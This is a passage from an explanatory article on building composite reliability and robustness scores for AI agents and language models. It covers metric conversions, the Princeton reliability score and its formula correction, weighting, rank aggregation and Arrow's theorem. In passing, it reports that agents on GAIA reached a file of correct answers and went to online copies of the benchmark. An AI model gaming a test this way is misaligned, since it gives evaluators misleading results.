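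Acharyya and colleagues build the margin into their test against equivalent wordings. They estimate the share of "Yes" answers for each wording and measure the gap between the new prompt's share and the nearest of these. For refusals, the equivalent wordings have shares of 0.70 (clean) and 0.60 (paraphrase), and the loyalty prompt has 0.40, so the gap is 0.20. The test detects a shift only if the gap exceeds a threshold, which they set from a small pilot study and the number of runs available. Adding wordings covers more of the harmless variation but makes the test less sensitive, because one of the estimates is more likely to fall near the new prompt's share by chance. If the total number of runs is fixed, each extra wording also leaves fewer runs for the others.

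## Combining the measurements into one score

Testing many requests under several kinds of perturbation produces a long list of results, but the shop's owner will probably want one number to compare with a rival system's. To produce that number, the tester has to decide how to average over runs and items, how to convert the results to a common scale, how much weight to give each result, and how to combine them. Each decision can change the number even if the system's behaviour stays the same.

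### Averaging over runs and items

Suppose the loyalty remark lowers the refusal rate on one request from 70% to 40% and raises it on another from 40% to 70%. If the tester pools the two requests first, the refusal rate is 55% in both conditions and the distance is 0. If the tester measures the distance for each request and then averages the two distances, the result is 0.30. The tester should therefore compare conditions within each item, average over the items in a perturbation family, and only then combine the families.

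The later averages determine how much each item counts. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, pooling the 165 GAIA tasks with the 26 from τ-bench would give GAIA 86% of the weight. Averaging the two benchmarks' results would instead give each τ-bench task about six times the weight of a GAIA task.

### Converting to a common scale

Accuracy is a percentage, a distance starts at 0, and the cost of a run has no upper limit. Testers usually convert every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. But the same behaviour can get very different scores on such a scale, as the loyalty shift from 14, 4 and 2 to 8, 6 and 6 shows:

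| Measure of the loyalty shift | Conversion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1 − flip rate | 1.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.075 bits | 1 − divergence | 0.93 |
| Wasserstein distance, 0.5 of 2 possible steps | 1 − distance/2 | 0.75 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, 0.27 | 1 − distance | 0.73 |
| Total variation, 0.30 | 1 − distance | 0.70 |
| Correct refusals, 8 against 14 | 8/14 | 0.57 |

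If a composite scores formatting with the divergence and loyalty with total variation, the system will look more sensitive to loyalty even if both shifts are the same size. Every family of perturbations therefore needs the same conversion from distance to score. The top of the scale also needs checking, because two clean sets of twenty refund runs differ by about 0.15 in total variation, so a perturbation with no effect would score about 0.85 on average rather than 1.

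### The Princeton reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues built the most detailed composite of this kind for AI agents. They argue that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. A company using the first agent can give those tasks to people. They took four dimensions of reliability from standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

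They repeated each task unchanged and also tested robustness with five paraphrases of it, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users. They also injected tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, and changed data formats, for example by renaming fields. After each task the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

The overall score is the average of three dimensions:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

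| Component | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed | 1/9 |
| Choice of actions | 1 − distance between runs | 1/18 |
| Order of actions | 1 − distance between runs | 1/18 |
| Resource consistency | e to the power of −v, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on | 1/9 |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² | 1/3 |
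| Robustness to faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ clean accuracy, at most 1 | 1/9 |
| Robustness to changed formats | The same ratio | 1/9 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | The same ratio | 1/9 |

The three dimensions have equal weights, but the individual metrics do not all have equal weights. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page about the metrics, explains that weighting all four consistency metrics equally would give the two action metrics half of the consistency score, so they share a third instead. Predictability has only one component, the Brier score, which compares stated confidence (from 0 to 1) with the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It therefore counts three times as much as robustness to paraphrase and six times as much as the order of actions. The researchers also report two narrower measures, calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate) and discrimination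 (whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right). Neither has its own weight, because the Brier score reflects both.

To convert the action metrics to scores, the paper subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 1, while the web page, which predates a correction to another metric, subtracts the square root of the divergence from 1. A divergence of 0.04 scores 0.96 under the first formula and 0.80 under the second. Only the first formula guarantees that the score for the choice of actions cannot fall below the score for their order.

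### Why safety is not in the average

GPT-4o also reads each agent's log and marks violations of rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several violations takes the highest. Rabanser and colleagues report the safety score separately because averaging it with the others would mask rare but severe failures. On the web page, they give a different reason, that safety concerns rule violations rather than task performance. In the post, they say they are still working on how to measure safety.

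The published scores support the first reason. All 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* have a safety score above their overall reliability, so adding safety to the average would raise every total. The agent in tenth place breaks a rule in 16% of tasks, but its safety score is 0.90, and including that score would raise its total from 0.76 to about 0.80.

Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that deletes a customer's records in 1% of tasks (severity 1) and an agent that makes a minor slip in 4% of tasks (severity 0.25) both score 0.99.

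### What the study found

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Among the components, calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Most agents handled tool faults and format changes well, but paraphrasing hurt some much more than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

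Two faults in the test material affected earlier results. Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors, and removing them improved predictability more than it improved any other dimension. An agent that confidently reports solving a task looks overconfident if its correct solution is marked as a failure. On GAIA, the agent could reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases agents went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The researchers closed both routes before the final version.

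### The correction to outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task. The preprint's formula for one task was:

1 − s² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance of the results. According to Princeton, the mistake was to use this variance, which divides by K − 1 for K runs instead of by K. When each result is either success or failure, s² is exactly K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p). With five runs, the ratio of s² to p(1 − p) is therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. For these tasks the formula gives −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so the score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers of the preprint noticed the problem.

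Princeton describes the fix as a switch to the population variance, which divides by K, but that change alone would not have been enough. The population variance of success-or-failure results is exactly p(1 − p), so the ratio would be 1 and every mixed task would still score 0. The corrected formula also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance that such results can have:

1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

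| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The post about the preprint reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, while the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Newer models and the repaired GAIA set-up account for some of the difference.

The corrected formula still flatters inconsistent agents. An agent that succeeds on each task with probability 0.5 should score 0, but five coin tosses never split evenly, and sometimes all five agree. All five agree in 1/16 of cases, four agree in 5/16 and three in 10/16, so the expected score is 1/16 + 5/16 × 0.36 + 10/16 × 0.04 = 0.2. In general:

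expected score = true score + (1 − true score) ÷ K

The same coin-tossing agent would average 0.5 with two runs and 0.05 with twenty, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. Removing the bias turns the reported 0.55 and 0.87 into about 0.44 and 0.84. A tester can also avoid the bias by doubling the share of pairs of runs that agree and subtracting 1. This score averages 0 for the coin-tossing agent, although a single task can score below zero.

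An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing every time. The last-place agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. Like PromptSensiScore, the metric counts five different wrong answers to one task as perfect agreement.

### The capped accuracy ratio

The three robustness components are ratios, so an agent whose accuracy is 30% in both conditions scores 1.0. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, although it is still right more than twice as often as the first. The researchers intended this because they wanted to separate robustness from accuracy, but someone who sees only the total may take a high robustness score to mean that the agent works well under perturbation. Of the 15 agents, the one with the highest robustness score (0.99) solves 50.3% of its tasks.

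The ratio also misses answers that change in opposite directions. Suppose a system decides 70 of 100 refund requests correctly in the clean condition. After a paraphrase, it gets 20 of those wrong but gets 20 others right. Accuracy is 70% both times and the ratio is 1.0, although the rewording changed the verdict for 40 customers, a flip rate of 0.40. The ratio misses these changes because it averages over items before comparing conditions, which also hid the loyalty effect on two requests.

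The cap introduces a bias in the other direction. Even if a perturbation has no effect, measured accuracy will differ slightly from the clean condition by chance. The cap discards only the gains, so an unaffected agent scores below 1 on average. With 130 runs per condition and an independent 70% chance of success on each, the expected ratio is about 0.97. With a 30% chance of success it is about 0.93, because the same random difference is larger relative to the lower accuracy. Testers should therefore report the uncapped ratio as well.

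A high ratio may also mean that the perturbation was weak. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the code they print, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive attempts. All three attempts fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If their experiments ran this code, agents received an error on only about 2% of calls, which may partly explain why so many agents scored 1.00 for robustness to faults.

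### How much the total depends on accuracy

According to the post, the metrics are designed so that gains in accuracy do not automatically raise reliability, but this is only partly true for predictability. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, because each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0.

Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency, 0.31 with robustness and 0.92 with the total. Predictability has a nominal weight of one third, but its scores range from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each span only 0.15, so it accounts for about 70% of the variation in the total. Putting every component on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them vary equally, and the ones that vary most contribute most to the differences between the agents' totals.

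The total also has no meaningful zero. Suppose a refund system looks up the order, tosses a coin to choose between the right and wrong decisions, and always reports 50% confidence. It follows the same steps at the same cost on every run and ignores the customer's wording. Its outcome consistency would be 0.2 and its action and resource scores 1, for a consistency of 0.73. Its predictability would be 0.75 and its robustness close to 1. Its total would be about 0.83, which would rank seventh among the 15 agents.

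This affects the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. The 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability, partly because of how the reliability score is built. The more specific results, such as the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, do not depend on the combined score.

### Weighting tests by the size of the edit

Golsefid, who tested four models on altered mathematics problems, combines results within a perturbation family into a score called Stability. It gives more weight to tests where the perturbation changed more of the text:

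Stability = sum of (correctness × severity) ÷ sum of severity

Severity is the share of characters that changed. Suppose a model answers three tests with severities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45. If it fails only the last, its accuracy is 0.67 and its Stability is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If it fails only the first, its accuracy is the same but its Stability is 0.92.

Giving harder tests more weight is reasonable, but the number of changed characters is a poor guide to difficulty. The loyalty sentence has a severity of 0.27 in the customer's short message, but in a 500-character letter its severity would be 0.04, giving it about a seventh of the weight. Golsefid grades conflicting instructions by how explicit they are but still weights them by the number of changed characters, so a short fake command from an administrator may count for less than a long, mild suggestion.

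Stability also measures whether answers are correct rather than whether they stay the same, and it does not adjust for how well the model does on clean problems. This changes the ranking of the two weaker models. The table averages Stability over the six families that should leave the answer unchanged, then divides by clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average Stability | Stability ÷ clean accuracy |
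|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o-mini gets more perturbed problems right than Phi-4-mini, but it loses a larger share of its clean performance. The average Stability is useful for choosing a model for messy input, while the ratio measures how much the perturbations disturb each model.

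### Multiplying two rates

Another composite score covers written answers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four office tasks: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents and extracting details from requests. They altered the spelling, tone, language, order of instructions or output format. GPT-4.1 then rated from 1 to 3 how closely each model's answers to the original and altered versions matched in content.

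The content delta is the share of pairs that score below 3. For those pairs only, the researchers compare the quality of the two answers, such as their completeness and faithfulness to the source. The quality delta is the share of them in which any quality rating changed, for better or worse. The overall score is:

score = 1 − (content delta × quality delta)

In their example, the content differs in 50 of 100 pairs and quality also changes in 15 of those 50, so the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Because the second rate covers only the pairs counted in the first, the product is the share of all pairs in which both content and quality changed, here 15 in 100. A model whose content changed in all 100 pairs and whose quality changed in 15 would also score 0.85.

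A change in content without a change in quality therefore doesn't lower the score. This suits summaries, where two different wordings can be equally useful, but not refunds. If rewording a request changed the reply from a wrong partial refund to an equally wrong full refund, the judge might rate both replies the same, and the score would not reflect that the customer got more money.

The score also depends on the number of quality ratings, because a change in any one of them counts. Question answering has five ratings and the summaries have two. If each rating independently changed by chance in 5% of pairs, at least one would change in 23% of pairs with five ratings and 10% of pairs with two. Bogavelli and colleagues run each model twice on identical prompts to measure this chance variation, but their formula does not subtract it.

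GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 91.0 out of 100, and GPT-4.1, which was also the judge, came second with 90.2. Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, scored 89.4, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, scored 69.5. Llama's content changed in 64% of pairs. Dividing the 30.5 points it lost by that figure suggests that quality changed in roughly half of those pairs, which the overall score alone does not show.

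### Which rule to combine them with

The Princeton score uses the arithmetic mean, so a gain on one component makes up for an equal loss on another. Other rules allow less of this compensation. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of 1/score, and a low score pulls it down further. The minimum allows no compensation, because only the worst score counts.

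Suppose we test two refund systems on three perturbation families. System A scores 0.95 on paraphrase, 0.95 on formatting and 0.55 on social pressure, which includes pleading and threats of bad reviews. System B scores 0.80 on all three.

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher score | A is ahead if its social-pressure score exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.817 | 0.800 | A | 0.50 |
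| Geometric mean | 0.792 | 0.800 | B | 0.57 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.765 | 0.800 | B | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.550 | 0.800 | B | 0.80 |

The choice of rule should depend on how customers will use the system. If the owner wants to know how consistent it is for a typical customer, the arithmetic mean is right, weighted by how often each kind of perturbation appears in the shop's mail. If 5% of messages contain social pressure and the rest contain only rewordings and odd formatting, A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.80. If customers deliberately use whatever phrase gets refunds, the minimum is a better guide, because they will all use the kind of perturbation that the system handles least consistently.

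The geometric mean suits a third situation, in which one message combines all three perturbations and the system has to stay consistent under each of them. If their effects are independent, A stays consistent with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.496 and B with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The geometric mean is the cube root of these products, so it also ranks B above A.

The geometric mean, unlike the arithmetic mean, can give a different ranking depending on whether the tester counts successes or failures. A's failure rates are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, with a geometric mean of 0.10, while B's is 0.20. The geometric mean therefore favours A when applied to failures, but B when applied to successes. The arithmetic mean favours A in both cases. The geometric mean is also 0 whenever any score is 0. The preprint's version of outcome consistency gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so a geometric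 mean over tasks would have been 0 for almost any agent.

The minimum score depends on chance and on the number of families. If B's true score is 0.80 on every family and the tester measures each on 100 requests, the measured scores will typically be off by 0.04. The lowest of three such scores averages about 0.77 and the lowest of ten about 0.74. A tester can compare the minimum scores of two systems only if both took the same families of tests, with the same number of requests in each.

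## How weights and the set of systems decide the ranking

Refund system A is steady under rewording and odd formatting but weak under social pressure, while system B is equally steady under all three. When the tester takes the arithmetic mean of the three families, A leads B by 0.817 to 0.800. The tester chooses to weight each family by one third, and the ranking can depend on that choice as well as on which other systems are in the comparison.

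### Weight and influence

A weight states how much a component should count. How much it actually counts in a ranking also depends on how far the systems differ on it. Suppose a score averages two uncorrelated components with equal weights, and their standard deviations across the systems are 0.20 and 0.02. Then:

variance of the score = ¼ × 0.20² + ¼ × 0.02² = 0.0100 + 0.0001

The component with the larger spread accounts for 99% of the variance, and the other hardly affects which system ranks first. Predictability's larger spread also gives it more influence on the ranking in the Princeton reliability score.

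Components are usually correlated, so the tester needs a more general formula:

influence of a component = weight × covariance with the total ÷ variance of the total

The influences add up to 1. Where two components vary together, the formula splits the shared part equally between them.

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven language models run a simulated online clothing shop and combined three measures of how well they did. Applying the formula to the published scores gives:

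| Component | Stated weight | Influence on the seven models' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Business (growth in the shop's net assets) | 70% | 87% |
| Reliability (orders shipped on time, returns handled) | 20% | 13% |
| Continuity (share of working periods attended) | 10% | 0% |

All seven models attended every working period, so continuity adds 0.1 to each total and does not affect their ranking. It does separate two of the scripted policies that the researchers ran for comparison. The one that attends but never acts scores 0.10, and the one that does nothing scores 0. How much a component affects the ranking therefore depends on the systems compared as well as on the formula.

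*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded 13 models on financial tasks and averaged nine measures with equal weights. The measure for avoiding duplicate tool calls ranges from 0.906 to 1.000, so it can change the gap between two models by at most about 0.01. The measure for choosing the right tools ranges from 0.109 to 0.896, so it can change the gap by almost 0.09. The conversion to a common scale also matters. Six of the measures are grades from 1 to 5, which the researchers divide by 5, so the lowest grade becomes 0.2 instead of 0.

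A tester could adjust the weights until each component's influence matches its intended importance. In the example with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.02, equal influence requires weights of 1/11 and 10/11. But a small spread may be mostly noise. If the low-spread component is a consistency rate of about 0.95, measured on 100 requests per system, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the adjusted score would give ten elevenths of its weight to differences that are mostly chance.

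### How much weight would change the leader

For two systems, the tester can calculate the weight at which the lead changes. Let w be the weight of social pressure, with the rest split equally between paraphrase and formatting. A's scores are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55, so its total is

0.95 − 0.40 × w

B scores 0.80 whatever the weights. A and B tie when w, the weight on social pressure, is 0.375, and B leads when w is higher. Equal weighting sets w to 0.333, so A's lead would disappear if the shop's owner considered social pressure slightly more important than either of the other two families.

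The tester can also cross this line by changing the number of families while keeping them equally weighted. Suppose the tester adds two more kinds of rewording, one casual and one formal, and each system scores the same on them as on paraphrase. With five families, A scores 0.87 and B still scores 0.80, because social pressure now has a weight of only 0.20. If the tester instead splits social pressure into pleading and threats, and A scores 0.55 on each, A's average over four families is 0.75 and B leads, although neither system has changed.

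### Counting the same thing twice

Published suites often contain near-duplicate benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averaged six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 open models. Two of the six, a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BBH) and a set of academic questions (MMLU-Pro), had a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average counted almost the same ranking twice.

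They summarise the overlap with a number they call effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (sum of λ)² ÷ sum of λ²

Here each λ is the variance of the scores along one independent direction. If six scores vary independently and equally, the result is 6, and if they all move together it is 1. The leaderboard's six scores give 1.7. Unequal spread also lowers the result. For example, the two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.02 would give 1.02. A low value can therefore mean that scores overlap, that one varies far more than the rest, or both.

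Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, but the leading model dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the six-benchmark ranking, and the set they found includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro. This makes sense, since a subset can only match a ranking that double-counts something by double-counting it too. Matching the full ranking closely therefore doesn't prove that a shorter suite is well balanced.

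The usual remedy is to average near-duplicates into one family before combining families. Princeton's score does this with its two action metrics. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for ranking systems on benchmarks, has an option to do this by giving each member of a group a weight of one divided by the group's size.

Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder, because correlations depend on the systems tested. Across all 4,576 models, scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and on reasoning about short stories (MuSR) had a correlation of about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. They also prove a limit on what an average can do with two such scores. If the correlation between them is ρ, no positive weights can make the total correlate with both by more than

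√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

For ρ = 0.5 the limit is 0.87, and for ρ = −0.64 it is 0.42. Perturbation scores could conflict in the same way. A system that never gives in to pleading may also ignore a customer's valid correction. If that pattern holds across the systems on a shortlist, the average of the two scores measures neither trait well.

### A new system can reverse the order of two others

Many composites rescale each measure so that the worst system in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. This is called min-max normalisation:

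rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Take three new systems, W, X and Y, with scores on two measures. Then add a fourth, Z, which does well on one measure and scores zero on the other:

| System | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Total without Z | Total with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| X | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
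| Z | 0.85 | 0.00 | – | 0.44 |

X leads W by 0.75 to 0.50 before Z is added. Adding Z puts W ahead by 0.81 to 0.75, although neither X nor W has changed. Z widens the range of measure 2 from 0.3 to 0.8, so W's deficit of 0.3 on that measure shrinks from the whole scale to three eighths of it. In effect, adding a system that nobody would choose has reduced the weight of measure 2.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the same weakness, because a new system changes the standard deviation. The tester can avoid this by fixing both ends of the scale in advance. Raghuvanshi and colleagues set the zero of their business score at the result of the scripted policy that attends but never acts, and the top at the result of the best scripted policy. A new model can then join the leaderboard without changing the other models' scores. For refunds, the natural ends are flip rates of 0 and 1.

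Rankings based on average ranks also depend on which systems are compared. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 older language models on a set of world history questions by accuracy, response time and answer length, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. The study then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all fifteen. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The study found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

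### Arrow's theorem

A tester might look for a better way to merge rankings that has no such defects. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none exists, if there are at least three systems and at least two measures and the method has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It produces one complete ranking without contradictions.
3. If every measure ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
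4. No single measure always decides the result.
5. The order of two systems depends only on how the measures order those two.

Each familiar method breaks at least one of them. Ranking by accuracy alone breaks condition 4, and averaging ranks breaks condition 5, as Claude 3 Opus showed. Majority voting, which puts one system above another if more measures favour it, can break condition 2. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from questions on formal logic:

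| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. The researchers searched combinations of three models and three measures and found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

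The theorem is about methods that use only the order of the systems. An average of scores on a fixed scale uses the distances between them, so the theorem does not rule it out. Adding a third system does not change A's average or B's. Rofin and colleagues checked this on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started from two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. Over 50 repetitions, the average count was 0 when systems were ranked by mean score and about 8 when they were ranked by average rank.

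The mean has this stability, but using it requires the strong assumption that a difference of 0.1 on paraphrase matters as much as a difference of 0.1 on social pressure. This assumption holds only if the tester has converted every perturbation family to the common scale in the same way and considers the results comparable. Combining rankings instead avoids the assumption, but Arrow's theorem limits which desirable properties the combined ranking can have.

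### Voting rules and the conditions for a majority ranking

One reply to the theorem is to accept that a condition will be broken and choose which one. Rofin and colleagues offer eight voting rules for doing this. One of them, the Copeland rule, counts how many other systems a system beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it. With this rule, newcomers changed the order only about 2.8 times in the GLUE experiment. The choice of rule also affected the ranking, with the human baseline rising by up to 13 places compared with the ranking by mean score. The systems on that leaderboard are now obsolete, but the comparison between rules does not depend on them.

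Some rules leave many systems tied, as the plurality rule, which counts first places, did with 25 of the 30 systems. Rules based on order also ignore the size of score differences, which matters most in a perturbation test. A beats B on paraphrase and formatting, so it wins on a majority of the three families, and it would still win if its score under social pressure fell from 0.55 to 0.

Gordienko and colleagues take another route and drop condition 1. Real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and majority voting meets the remaining conditions if the combinations have enough structure. They describe three sufficient kinds:

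- **Single-peaked.** The systems can be lined up so that each measure has one favourite position, and a system's rank falls the further it lies from that position on either side. Refund systems ordered from rigid to pliable might fit this pattern.
- **Group-separable.** Any group of three or more systems can be split in two so that each measure puts one part entirely above the other.
- **Nearly unanimous.** Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair.

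The guarantee for the single-peaked and group-separable cases also needs an odd number of measures.

In tests of 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures on the 57 subjects, majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. However, 60 of the 83 model sets were random draws of only three to five models, and larger sets satisfied the conditions less often.

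The success of majority voting also depends on how similar the measures are. With three measures of accuracy, practically every case was single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, 39.79% of cases were single-peaked, and 80.84% still gave a ranking without cycles. Majority voting therefore works best when the measures nearly duplicate one another, which is also when a tester least needs a rule for combining them.

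When none of the conditions holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking directly whether the majority ranking has a cycle. If it does, the tester looks for one system that beats every other, and failing that, for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, only 4 satisfied one of the conditions, but 40 had a ranking without cycles. Another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

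### How much published rankings move

Four studies tested how much their rankings depend on the weights or the rule. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had four models complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser and combined completion, accuracy and the presence of patterns typical of human behaviour.

| Study | Systems | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
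| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | Random weights, moderately close to equal | Leader changes in 19% of draws |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 | Dropped one measure, rebalanced groups, took the median | At most one pair swaps; same top three |
| Raghuvanshi and colleagues | 7 | Two other sets of weights | Fifth and sixth can swap; the rest hold |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 4 | Three other sets of weights | Order unchanged |

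The tests behind these seemingly contradictory results were not equally severe. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of six weights. When they made every possible set of weights equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws and 23 different models reached the top. When they kept most weights between about 10% and 23%, around an equal share of 17%, the leader changed in 12% of draws. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. With thousands of models, many of them variants of one another, several are bound to have nearly equal scores at the top.

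Dropping one of nine measures changes the weights much less than dropping one of three families. Each of the other eight measures gains little more than one percentage point, while each of the other two families goes from 33% to 50%.

The usual summary statistic, Kendall's tau, can also hide a change of leader. It is the share of pairs of systems that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so one swap gives 0.974, the lowest value Cao and colleagues found for any change of aggregation. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard of 4,576 models gave 0.946, which is almost as high, but about 280,000 pairs changed order and a different model came first.

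Some rankings are stable because the systems come in nearly the same order on every component of the score. In the simulated shop, the top four models come in the same order on business and on reliability, and all seven tie on continuity, so no positive weights could reorder those four. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash can trade places. Gemini is ahead on business and GPT-5.6 Sol on reliability, so GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead once the weight of reliability exceeds about half that of business. This is good evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the leading model, did best on the tasks tested, but it gives little indication of how a score would behave for systems with different strengths.

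The comparison with people in the same study is less secure. Human experts averaged 0.708 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.700. The sensitivity analysis covers only the models, but on the published business component alone, DeepSeek scores higher than the experts, 0.614 to 0.599.

Other choices moved rankings more than the weights did. When Cao and colleagues replaced the model that graded the answers, two pairs of systems swapped places, including second and third, while no change in the aggregation method swapped more than one pair. In Fernandez and colleagues' study, the treatment of unfinished sessions mattered most. Qwen3-VL, which often quit early, scored 26.4 out of 100 and ranked fourth when they counted every session, but scored 48.3 and ranked third when they counted only sessions with enough data to judge. No change of weights shifted its score by more than 4 points.

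### Checks to run

A tester can run most of these checks in a few minutes on scores that already exist. Applied to refund systems A and B, they give:

| Check | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | A leads, 0.817 to 0.800 |
| Leave out paraphrase, or formatting | B leads, 0.80 to 0.75 |
| Leave out social pressure | A leads, 0.95 to 0.80 |
| Random weights, every combination equally likely | B leads in 39% of draws |
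| Random weights, moderately close to equal | B leads in 35% of draws |
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum | B leads |
| Majority of families | A leads |
| Repeat the test with new requests | B leads in about 29% of repeats |

The random weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to 1 and has a setting that controls how closely they cluster around equal shares. The moderate row uses the same setting as the 19% result of Sha and Zhao. The last row assumes that the tester measured each system on 100 separate requests per family and that the measured scores are the true ones. Gordienko and colleagues ran a similar check by resampling exam questions. The winning model still beat every other model in 87.1% of resamples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

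The percentages for random weights depend on which weights the tester considers possible, so they are not probabilities that B is better. The owner can usually narrow the range of possible weights. Typical customers seldom apply social pressure, so its weight for them is far below 0.375 and A leads. For customers who have learned which phrases work, its weight may well be above one half, in which case B leads. The random draws are more useful when nobody can say what the weights should be.

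Rofin and colleagues' toolkit reverses this check by searching for weights under which a given system beats every other by weighted majority. On SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems. T5, for instance, could win if two tasks shared all the weight. A supplier can run the same search privately and publish only the weights that favour its system, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier fixed the weights before seeing the scores.

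## What a single coherence score hides, and what to report with it

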